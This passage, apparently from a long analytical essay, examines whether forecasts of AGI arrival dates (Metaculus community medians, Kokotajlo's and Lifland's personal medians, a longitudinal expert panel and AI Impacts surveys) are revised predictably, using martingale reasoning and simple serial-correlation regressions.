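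If her probabilities are reversed, with 40% on 2035 and 60% on 2095, her median starts at 2095. The same study now has a 46% chance of moving her median to 2035, so she can expect it to fall by almost 28 years, to about 2067, even if she doesn't underreact to evidence. Forecasters in 2020 had late medians for AGI, so some of the later fall in those medians could have happened for the same reason.

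The effect doesn't depend on having only two scenarios. *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching* (2024) works out which later medians Bayesian updating can produce, using a construction that pairs early outcomes with late ones. To apply this construction to AGI dates, suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly from 2026 to 2126, so her median is 2076. A report will narrow this down to two equally likely dates exactly 50 years apart, such as 2036 and 2086. Her cumulative probability will then reach 50% at the earlier date. She is therefore certain today that her median will move earlier, to 2051 on average, whichever pair the report gives. Her probability of AGI by 2076 will stay at 50% in every case.

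The example is simpler than any real study, but it shows how little a falling median proves. The paper also gives a limit on how confidently a forecaster can expect her median to fall. If she thinks there is a probability p that her later median will be earlier than some date, she must already give the event at least a p/2 chance of happening before that date. Someone who is 80% sure that next year's median will be earlier than 2040 must already put the chance of AGI before 2040 at 40% or more.

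This gives a way to judge a large fall in a forecaster's median. Suppose it moved from 2070 to 2033. If she originally gave AGI a 30% chance by 2033, she could have thought the move up to 60% likely. If she gave it only 5%, she could have thought the move at most 10% likely. Her original median is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the medians alone whether the move should have shocked her.

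Medians also don't add up the way averages do, as a comment on *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent* notes. For example, a forecaster might give equal probability to three scenarios, in which a weak form of AGI arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2050 and a strong form follows in 2050, 2041 or 2051 respectively. Her median dates are 2040 and 2050, ten years apart, but her median gap is only one year. She can give all three medians without contradicting herself.

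People who say they have "a two-year timeline" rarely say whether they mean a median, an average or the most likely date. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) notes that economic surveys are similarly ambiguous, since they generally ask for a single number without specifying the type. It shows that whether forecasts pass a rationality test can depend on which type is assumed. In a New York Federal Reserve survey, people's forecasts of their own income failed the test when treated as averages or as medians, but passed when treated as forecasts of the most likely value. For two exchange rates, the forecast that the rate will stay the same passed when treated as something close to an average, but failed when treated as a median.

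### Log-odds

Some analysts convert probabilities into log-odds before studying changes. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The conversion is appealing for unlikely events because it treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to a rise from 50% to 67%. Both roughly double the odds. It also suits Bayes's rule, under which the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the log-odds add up.

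But log-odds are not martingales either. If a forecaster is at 10% and will move to 5% or 15% with equal chances, the expected revision in her probability is zero. In log-odds, she starts at −2.20 and moves to −2.94 or −1.73, which average −2.34. The fall is larger than the rise on this scale, so a tester using log-odds would find a downward drift that isn't in her probabilities.

Above 50%, the expected drift in log-odds is upward. The forecaster waiting for the study starts with log-odds of 0.41 for AGI by 2040, and her expected next value is 0.47. A good forecaster's log-odds should drift away from zero on average, at least while her revisions are too small to cross 50%.

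The distortion hardly matters for small revisions. If the forecaster at 10% moved only to 9% or 11%, her average log-odds would change by about 0.005. It does matter for large revisions, and AGI forecasts have had some. Log-odds also become infinite when a question resolves and the probability becomes 0% or 100%, so a tester would have to leave out the final jump, with the effect shown in the die example.

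### Probabilities for a fixed year

The best series to test is the probability that AGI, under a fixed definition, arrives by a fixed year. The derivation in the first section applies to it exactly, and it is well defined even if AGI may never arrive. Because the 1-in-x limit applies to it, nobody can dismiss a large rise as the effect of a remote tail.

A researcher needs more than the published dates to build such a series. A median of 2070 means that the forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but it doesn't give the chance by 2035. Some sources record the whole probability distribution, from which a researcher can read the chance by any year. If a source gives only the median, the researcher has to guess the shape of the distribution to get a probability for 2035, and the test would then partly measure that guess.

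The choice of year also matters. In 2020, a forecaster who put AGI decades away might have given almost no chance of AGI by 2023, so her probability for that year would have had little room to move. The same is true of a very late year if she is nearly certain that AGI will have arrived by then. A year in between is more informative, but the researcher should choose it before seeing how the probabilities moved. Otherwise the researcher may pick the year with the most striking rise.

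Even when it gives a probability for a fixed year, the Metaculus community forecast needn't be a martingale, because it is a median across forecasters, and a median of martingales needn't be a martingale. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30%, 30% and 50%, and all agree that a forthcoming report is equally likely to be good or bad. The first and third won't change their forecasts in response to the report. The second will go to 60% if it is good and to 0% if it is bad. The median is 30% now and will be 50% after a good report or 30% after a bad one, so its expected value is 40%, even though no individual expects their own forecast to rise on average.

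Each person's expected revision is zero. But the crowd's median, now 30%, will be 50% after a good report and 30% after a bad one, so its expected next value is 40%. The average of the three forecasts is about 37% now and will be either 47% or 27%, so its expected revision is also zero. When individual forecasts are available, it is therefore better to test each person's series, or the average of a fixed group of people, than the crowd's median.

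## The Metaculus dates for artificial general intelligence

Most of the argument about slow updating concerns two questions that Metaculus opened in 2020. Forecasters predict when a certain kind of AI will first be announced, and anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. The headline figure is the median date from a changing crowd, which makes it poorly suited to a martingale test. But critics had this figure in mind, and its record covers almost seven years.

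### The two questions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020. Its introduction cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, and a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Aguirre hoped forecasters on the site could narrow that range.

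To count as weakly general, a single system must do several things that an ordinary college graduate can do. A bundle of separate programs, each good at one task, doesn't count. The system must pass a Turing test, solve the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It must also be able to explain what it is doing.

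The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a saved copy of the page, gives most of the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges send text, images and audio and try hard to expose it as a machine. Given written instructions and suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must also average at least 90% on a test covering many academic subjects and pass a programming test. The easier question has no robotics requirement, so the two dates can move apart. Below, "weak AGI" means the easier standard and "general AI" the harder one.

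Both dates also depend on how people interpret the rules. For the two-hour Turing test, one successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. They can also clarify the wording of an open question. If a clarification makes the criteria easier to meet, the forecast date should move earlier even though nobody has learned anything about AI. That change would not count as a revision.

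### How Metaculus computes the date

On a date question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus averages the latest distribution from each forecaster, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. The community's probability of AGI by a given year is therefore a weighted average of individual probabilities, whereas on a yes-or-no question Metaculus publishes their weighted median.

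The weights fall quickly with a forecast's age. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest (1) to newest, forecast n has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 or so forecasts hold half of the total weight. Metaculus users have a rule of thumb that it takes about √N new forecasts to substantially change the community's prediction on a question with N forecasters. When one AGI question had 298 forecasters, almost 18 new forecasts came in during a single week, and the median moved from 2043 to 2039.

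### The dates from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the medians that can be recovered from saved copies of Metaculus pages and from people who quoted them at the time.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 2022 | 2033 | | Alexander |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 | artifex |
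| September 2022 | | July 2043 | artifex |
| March–July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
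| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Some dates in the left-hand column are approximate. The Decoder's article is undated, but it mentions GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July 2023. The article dates the reading of October 2042 to "about a year ago", which must mean before the sudden fall to 2033 in April 2022, or the two reports would contradict each other. The last row dates from between 26 July and 26 October 2026.

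The table also doesn't show how the dates moved in 2021. People who plotted them noticed that they drifted later throughout that year, then became sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023. One commenter found the 2021 drift odd, because plenty of research that year suggested that larger models would keep improving. The famous models that could explain a change in forecasts, such as PaLM and DALL-E 2, came out in 2022, after the drift seemed to have ended. Others thought the data were too noisy to date the turning point to a month, and one saw a single sharp shift to earlier dates in early 2022, with little change afterward.

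If the 2021 evidence did favour earlier dates, the forecasters revised theirs in the wrong direction. That would be a worse fault than underreaction, but a test for serial correlation could miss it, because a drift towards later dates followed by a move to earlier ones looks like a reversal. The passage of time explains only a little of the drift, since a year without AGI should move a median that is decades away by a few months at most.

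The large falls all happened before the middle of 2023. Since then, the weak AGI date has moved about 20 months later and the general AI date about 11 months earlier, with swings of up to three years in between. The revisions in one direction therefore came mainly in one episode in 2022 and 2023, though many people assume they were a long run. Yudkowsky made his complaint in the middle of that episode, and the weak AGI date then fell by another seven years. Anyone who expected further falls after that would have been wrong about weak AGI for most of the next three years.

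### Testing the revisions

Of the ten revisions in the weak AGI column, six moved the date earlier and four moved it later. The average revision was −2.2 years. Regressing each revision on the one before gives a slope of about 0.6, which would indicate serious smoothing if it were reliable. The slope is about two standard errors from zero by the 1/√n rule.

That rule doesn't hold here, because three large falls produce nearly all of the slope. If the series starts with the 2023 reading instead, the slope is −0.04.

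The general AI column has nine revisions, with an average of −3.0 years and a slope of about −0.4. The negative slope is more likely due to the choice of readings than to Metaculus forecasters overreacting to news about general AI while underreacting to news about weak AGI. Artifex quoted the dates from July and September 2022 to show how far the median could swing, so they are not a fair sample. Without them, the slope is 0.05.

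None of these four slopes is very reliable, because the gaps between readings range from about three weeks to about two years and the readings are only the ones someone happened to save.

When the median date is near, the passage of time without AGI also pushes it much later. In December 2024, the community gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 29 October 2025 and a 75% chance of arriving by the end of January 2031. Suppose a single forecaster with this forecast learned only that weak AGI had not arrived by 29 October 2025. She would have 75% of her probability left, so her new median would be the date at which her old distribution reached 62.5%, which is around the start of 2029. The community's actual median at the end of October 2025 was 17 October 2027, less than five months later than in December 2024.

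So the moves to later dates in 2025 don't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress. Either they had seen other evidence for an early arrival that offset most of the effect of time passing, or many of them had not removed the probability they had given to dates already past.

Where a saved page includes quartiles, they can be used to estimate the probability of AGI by a fixed date, which is a much better series to test. The next table gives these estimates, made by drawing a straight line between the quartiles. The line is a guess about the shape of the distribution, but the true probability must lie between the probabilities at the two quartiles on either side of the cutoff date. The cutoff for general AI is the community's median from February 2025, so the estimate for that month needs no guess. The cutoff for weak AGI is the start of 2028, which falls between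 the outer quartiles in every reading.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI before 2028 | General AI by 4 April 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 December 2024 | 54% | |
| 22 February 2025 | | 50% |
| 18 July 2025 | 56% | |
| 31 August 2025 | 56% | |
| About 30 October 2025 | just over 50% | 33% |
| 20 March 2026 | just under 50% | below 50% |
| 20 June 2026 | 43% | 32% |
| July–October 2026 | 54% | 44% |

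The chance of weak AGI before 2028 fell by about 13 points over most of a year, regained nearly all of that within four months at most, and ended where it had started. The chance of general AI dropped by 17 points in 2025, hardly changed over the next eight months and then rose by 12. There are too few readings for a regression, but they show no steady movement in either direction. They also begin two years after the large fall in the forecast dates, so they can't show whether forecasters in 2022 should have moved sooner.

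Nobody appears to have published a formal test for serial correlation in either AGI series. People have fitted trend lines, but these do not test for serial correlation. One commenter fitted a line to the dates from 2022 onwards, found them falling by 16 years per year, and jokingly extended the line to predict that AGI would arrive on Halloween 2023. A median falling that fast soon reaches the current date, so the trend could not have lasted whatever the forecasters did.

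A proper test would use the daily history of both questions, convert it to probabilities for a few years chosen in advance, and follow a fixed group of forecasters. The data for this exist, because Metaculus keeps each person's forecasts.

### Momentum on a thousand other questions

After Alexander wrote that Metaculus forecasts seemed to move predictably, one user collected about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and checked whether each day's change in the community forecast was correlated with the previous day's change.

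The changes tended to reverse, so a forecast that rose one day would, on average, fall the next. The analyst attributed this to noise. On a question with few forecasters, one person with an unusual opinion can push the community forecast up, and the next few people will bring it back down. The data fit this explanation, since the reversals were strongest on questions with few predictions.

On the largest questions, the correlation was slightly positive. The analyst estimated it by eye at perhaps 0.1. He then repeated the exercise for changes over two days and longer. He concluded that he had needed to "torture the data" to find slight momentum, and he wasn't fully convinced that it existed.

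This is decent evidence against the general version of Yudkowsky's charge, at least for day-to-day changes. It is much weaker evidence about the AGI dates. Noise lowers the measured correlation, so it can hide real momentum. Suppose the community forecast takes three months to adjust to a piece of news, and random entries also move it by a point or two every day. The daily changes will mostly reflect the random entries, and the slow movement will be visible only over weeks. Unlike most yes-or-no questions, the AGI questions also may not resolve for years, so forecasters have less reason to keep their entries up to date.

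### Stale forecasts and new forecasters

A crowd's forecast can drift even if every member updates perfectly whenever she visits the site. Suppose 1,800 people each give AGI a 20% chance by some year, and all of them would raise that to 40% after seeing a new model. If ten of them return each week to enter the new figure, the community forecast will be about 22% after one week, 24% after two, 30% after six and 35% after twelve. Anyone watching the published number could predict its direction for months, even though nobody has underreacted.

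Recency weighting makes this lag much shorter than in a simple average, which would have reached only about 21% after twelve weeks. The lag also depends on how many people return. A striking new model brings many visitors at once, so the community forecast may adjust within days to the most important news but slowly to other news.

Old entries left traces in the weak AGI distribution, which in August 2025 still had 0.1% of its probability before March 2020. In the argument over Yudkowsky's remarks, artifex noted that the community gave a 4% chance that AGI had already been developed. He agreed that the medians move in predictable ways, even after allowing for skew, and attributed this to a shortage of attention. Almost everyone on the site is an unpaid volunteer, there are thousands of questions, and people put their effort into tournaments with prizes. In his view, finding such an inconsistency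 shows that someone has looked closely at one question, not that they forecast better than the crowd.

That defence seems fair to the individual forecasters, but the criticism of the published dates remains valid. If the median moves predictably because of neglect, a reader can still improve on it by guessing where it will go next.

Changes in the group of forecasters cause a different problem. The weak AGI question had about 20 forecasters at the start, 747 when The Decoder wrote about it and roughly 1,800 by late 2026. The 2050 date from early 2020 was therefore the opinion of about 20 people, who may have had little influence on the date three years later.

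Newcomers can come to hold most of the weight in the median within a few months. Between 22 December 2024 and 18 July 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 1,531 to 1,663. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 132 newcomers would have held about 82% of the weight by July. Many earlier forecasters surely did update, so the true share was lower. But the median could still have moved a long way without anyone changing their mind. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join when AI is in the news, the median would tend to move earlier.

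Departures have the same effect. Metaculus gives an example in which three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community forecast drops to 50%.

Copying could also make the community forecast slower to reflect new information. If newcomers enter something close to the existing forecast, their own information gets into the median only gradually. Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens, to stop the earliest entries from influencing the rest, but on the AGI questions it has been visible for years. There is little evidence on copying, though the user who tested the 1,000 questions admitted that when he returned to an old forecast, he usually moved towards the community forecast.

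### Why an average of good forecasts can lag

Economists have studied the same problem in surveys of professional forecasters. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) that successive revisions to the average of many rational forecasts can be positively correlated, even though no individual's revisions are predictable from her own past revisions.

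They considered two ways this can happen. In one, people update only occasionally but use all the available information when they do. Stale entries on Metaculus arise the same way. In the other, everyone updates all the time, but each person sees different, imperfect evidence.

As an example of differing evidence, suppose a large group of forecasters all start with an average AGI date of 2050, and AGI will in fact arrive in 2040. Each month, each forecaster gets a private clue equal to the true date plus a random error. A single clue is about as reliable as her starting opinion, so she moves halfway to the clue.

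The random errors cancel across the group, so the average clue is 2040 and the average forecast moves halfway there, to 2045. After the second clue, each forecaster gives two-thirds of the weight to her clues and one-third to her starting opinion, and the average forecast becomes about 2043. After the third, it is 2042.5. The group's average falls every month, so a fall in one month predicts a fall in the next.

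An individual can't make that prediction for herself. If her first clue was 2030, she moves her forecast to 2040. The clue might have been early because AGI is near or because of random error, and moving halfway correctly allows for both. Her best guess for the next clue is 2040, which would leave her forecast unchanged. Over many such questions, she couldn't use her past revisions to predict the next one.

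Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured the lag by regressing the average forecast error on the average revision. For professional forecasts of US inflation, the coefficient was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation turned out, on average, about 1.2 points higher than the revised forecast. If the lag came from infrequent updating, the typical forecaster updated every six to seven months. If it came from differing evidence, forecasters gave new information slightly less than half of the weight in their forecasts.

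This result weakens any inference from the Metaculus median about individual forecasters, but it doesn't fully excuse them. In the example, the clues are private and nobody sees the group's average, whereas Metaculus publishes the average continuously. A forecaster who saw it move from 2050 to 2045, and knew that each person had moved halfway to their own clue, could work out that the average clue was 2040 and move her forecast there immediately. If everyone did this, the lag would disappear after a month.

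Real forecasters can't interpret the average so exactly, because they don't know who has updated, on what evidence, or how many people copied each other. But Metaculus displays everyone's combined opinion, and much of the important news about AI is public. So if the AGI medians do have momentum, then of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's two explanations, infrequent updating is more plausible than private evidence.

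Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer ran the same regression on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). For a rational individual, the coefficient should be zero, whatever private evidence others have. They confirmed that average forecasts of economic and financial variables mostly underreacted. But the individual coefficients were typically negative, with exceptions that included short-term interest rates. When a forecaster raised her forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of the new figure, so she had raised it too much.

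The average forecast in a survey can therefore underreact even when the individuals overreact. Each person makes too much of her own evidence, but the average moves too little because nobody takes enough account of what the others have seen. If AGI forecasters are like these economists, telling Metaculus members to update faster because their median creeps in one direction would be the wrong advice for many of them. To find out whether they are, a researcher has to follow the same people from one forecast to the next, because the median doesn't show how individuals revise.

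## Repeated forecasts by the same people

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are among the few people whose public record of AGI dates is long enough to test. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In early 2026, after several newspapers had misreported how their views had changed, Lifland gathered both men's old forecasts in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

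They use "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All the dates are medians.

### Lifland's nine medians

| Date of forecast | Median | Revision (years) | Lifland's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | −10 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 | Forgotten, but probably fast progress such as GPT-4 |
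| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 | Early results from his group's forecasting model, and high scores on an AI research benchmark |
| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 | Results from two versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow their users down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 | Early results from a new model |
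| January 2026 | 2035 | 0 | The new model, with his own adjustments |

The median fell five times in a row, by a total of 29 years, and then rose twice. Nordhaus's regression compares each revision with the one before it. Without an intercept, the slope is the sum of the products of these pairs divided by the sum of the squared earlier revisions.

| Earlier revision, x | Next revision, y | x × y | x² |
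| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −12 | 120 | 100 |
| −12 | −3 | 36 | 144 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 9 |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| −1 | +2 | −2 | 1 |
| +2 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | | 170 | 271 |

The slope is 170/271, or about 0.63. At face value, a revision of −10 years tends to be followed by another of about −6 years, which is stronger smoothing than most of the economic studies found. Adding an intercept only changes the slope to 0.64, so a steady drift isn't inflating it.

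But the first pair supplies 120 of the 170. Without it, the slope is 50/171, or about 0.29.

The 1/√n rule can't show how much of this is due to chance, because there are so few revisions and two of them are very large. A cruder check keeps the sizes of the revisions and assumes that each was equally likely to go up or down. A slope of 0.63 or more would then occur one time in 32. That looks mildly suspicious, but in July 2022 Lifland's median was almost 30 years away and his distribution had "a fat right tail", so even a good forecaster in his position could have expected the median to fall more often than it rose.

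Lifland's revisions got smaller mostly because he recorded his forecasts more often. His two large revisions cover gaps of about a year and 18 months, and all the others cover six months or less. His median fell at a rate of eight years per year between July 2022 and January 2024, and at about six years per year during 2024.

The early entries are also the least reliable. Lifland reconstructed the one for 2021 from a later remark that his views had been "roughly similar" to those of the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had given about a 50% chance by 2060 to "transformative AI", a related but different milestone.

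Lifland's old remarks contain some probabilities for a fixed year, which are better for testing. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, and in July 2022 he gave it about 20%. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, so his chance of AGI by 2036 must have been at least 50%. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, then under the 1-in-x limit he should have thought in 2022 that a rise to 50% was at most 40% likely. The rise was large, but a good forecaster could have made it. Since mid-2024 his medians have all been 2035 or earlier, so his probability for 2036 never fell back below 50%.

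One of Lifland's explanations does sound like underreaction. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards them. Three years later he moved his own date earlier, partly because he had spent time with such people. Their opinions were already available in 2021, when Kokotajlo's median was 2029. But Lifland may have been right to wait for better evidence before trusting them.

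### Kokotajlo's fall and rise

Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It was 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 by December 2022, where it stayed for two years. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025 and 2030 in November 2025. In January 2026 it was December 2030.

The two early falls of 20 years each are mostly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo had entered a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus, which Lifland guessed "maybe" meant a median of 2070. By early 2020 the entry was 40%, which Lifland converted to a median of 2050. Kokotajlo's own number had moved by ten percentage points, and the first 20-year fall comes from an assumption about the rest of his distribution. The figure for November 2020 is based on Kokotajlo's 50% chance that the "point of no return", rather than AGI, would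 come by 2030.

The same regression on his 15 entries gives a slope of 0.52, which falls to 0.05 without the first pair of revisions. The 0.52 reflects Lifland's two conversions and a change of milestone, so it is not evidence of smoothing.

The forecast also changed while its median stayed at 2027, since two years without AGI should by themselves have pushed such a near median later.

His four moves in 2025 and January 2026 were all towards later dates, which could look like underreaction, but in the opposite direction from the one critics usually allege. He gave reasons for some of them. In February 2025 he was persuaded by an argument from Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had made him open to it. The August figure followed a conversation with the AI researcher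 Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Since he and Lifland share a model and persuade each other, their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

Some of these revisions came from changes in modelling rather than from news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years compared with April. The group attributed more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

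The proof that revisions average zero assumes a forecaster who has already worked out everything her information implies. Real forecasters also revise their dates when they find mistakes in their reasoning, and these revisions look the same as responses to news when only the dates are listed. But a forecaster who suspects her model errs in one direction should allow for it before finding the error. Lifland tried this in April 2025. Two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but his own median was 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or incomplete. Three months later, he corrected the model and moved his AGI date later again, by two years.

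### The updates of 2026

In 2026 the group began updating its forecasts about every quarter, and gave dates for two milestones that come before TED-AI. An Automated Coder exists when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

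| Update | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both about 1.5 years earlier |
| August | Slightly earlier overall | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | Slightly earlier overall |
| November | | All authors: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

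The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. After new models and revised measurements, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

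Anyone who had noticed Kokotajlo's four moves in a row towards later dates, and had bet on a fifth, would have lost.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier and said they felt "somewhat more confident" in them. They had added two ways to predict the Automated Coder, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and the other from AI companies' revenue. They also decided that all their forecasts would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had already been assuming it. For anyone who hadn't, the new assumption makes the date earlier even if their view of AI hasn't changed, so a tester should remove that part of the change before counting the rest as a revision.

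The next update came less than three months later and was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters. That low probability matters for judging whether the later revision reflects poor reasoning or surprise.

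All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They named METR's report as the most influential of many pieces of evidence.

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the coder was mid-2028. The 2027 date in his November revision is for the researcher. A company that could do without human researchers could presumably do without human programmers as well, so his date for the coder must have moved by more than the difference of about a year between the two dates.

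The change is easier to see for TED-AI. Lifland's median was around mid-2033 after the April update. In November, the most cautious author gave TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's old median alone isn't enough to compute the size of his revision.

Others immediately disagreed about whether such revisions were too late or too large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many came from people "fixing their failure to update previously", who should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He also worried that some people were now overreacting.

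Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. METR's estimate concerned AI research and didn't show that progress there would carry over to every other kind of expert work. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

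Tadepalli also found the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters respond more strongly to signs of fast progress than to signs of slow progress, their dates will drift earlier, and an outsider could predict the drift. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later throughout the second half of 2025, which is some evidence against this asymmetry.

The next few updates will be a small test of these criticisms. Further moves towards earlier dates would suggest that forecasters had been slow to revise their forecasts, and a partial reversal would suggest that they had overreacted.

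### A panel that answered twice

A panel of many people who answer the same question repeatedly is more representative of AI forecasters than two forecasters who work together. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. The original answers came from the first wave, in the summer of 2025.

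Panellists forecast how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists give a probability to each level, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. Because the year is fixed and the expected level is a mean, a good forecaster's expected levels should form a martingale.

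The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves.

| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups moved up, but individuals varied far more. Of the 264 panellists, 74% stayed within one level of their old answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each large change, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four.

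The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely also rose, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7, with 38%, to level 8, with 43%.

Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below them, so they closed about half the gap. They may have been too slow to accept what the experts already believed, or the news of those nine months may have surprised them more because they had expected less from AI. One revision per person isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

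For the same reason, nobody can yet use this question to calculate a serial correlation, which needs at least three answers from each person. Having 264 people on the panel doesn't make up for having too few answers from each, because they all lived through the same nine months of AI news.

The eighth wave also included a new question about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047. When the panel answers this question again, a martingale test can be applied to the chance of agreement before 2100, but not to the median year.

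### Surveys with new respondents each time

The surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, go back further and are much larger. They ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the group calls high-level machine intelligence. They also ask when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares three rounds of the surveys.

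| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machine intelligence moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one. Over the same periods, the date for full automation moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to see what news before 2022 could have moved the first date slightly earlier and the second 28 years later.

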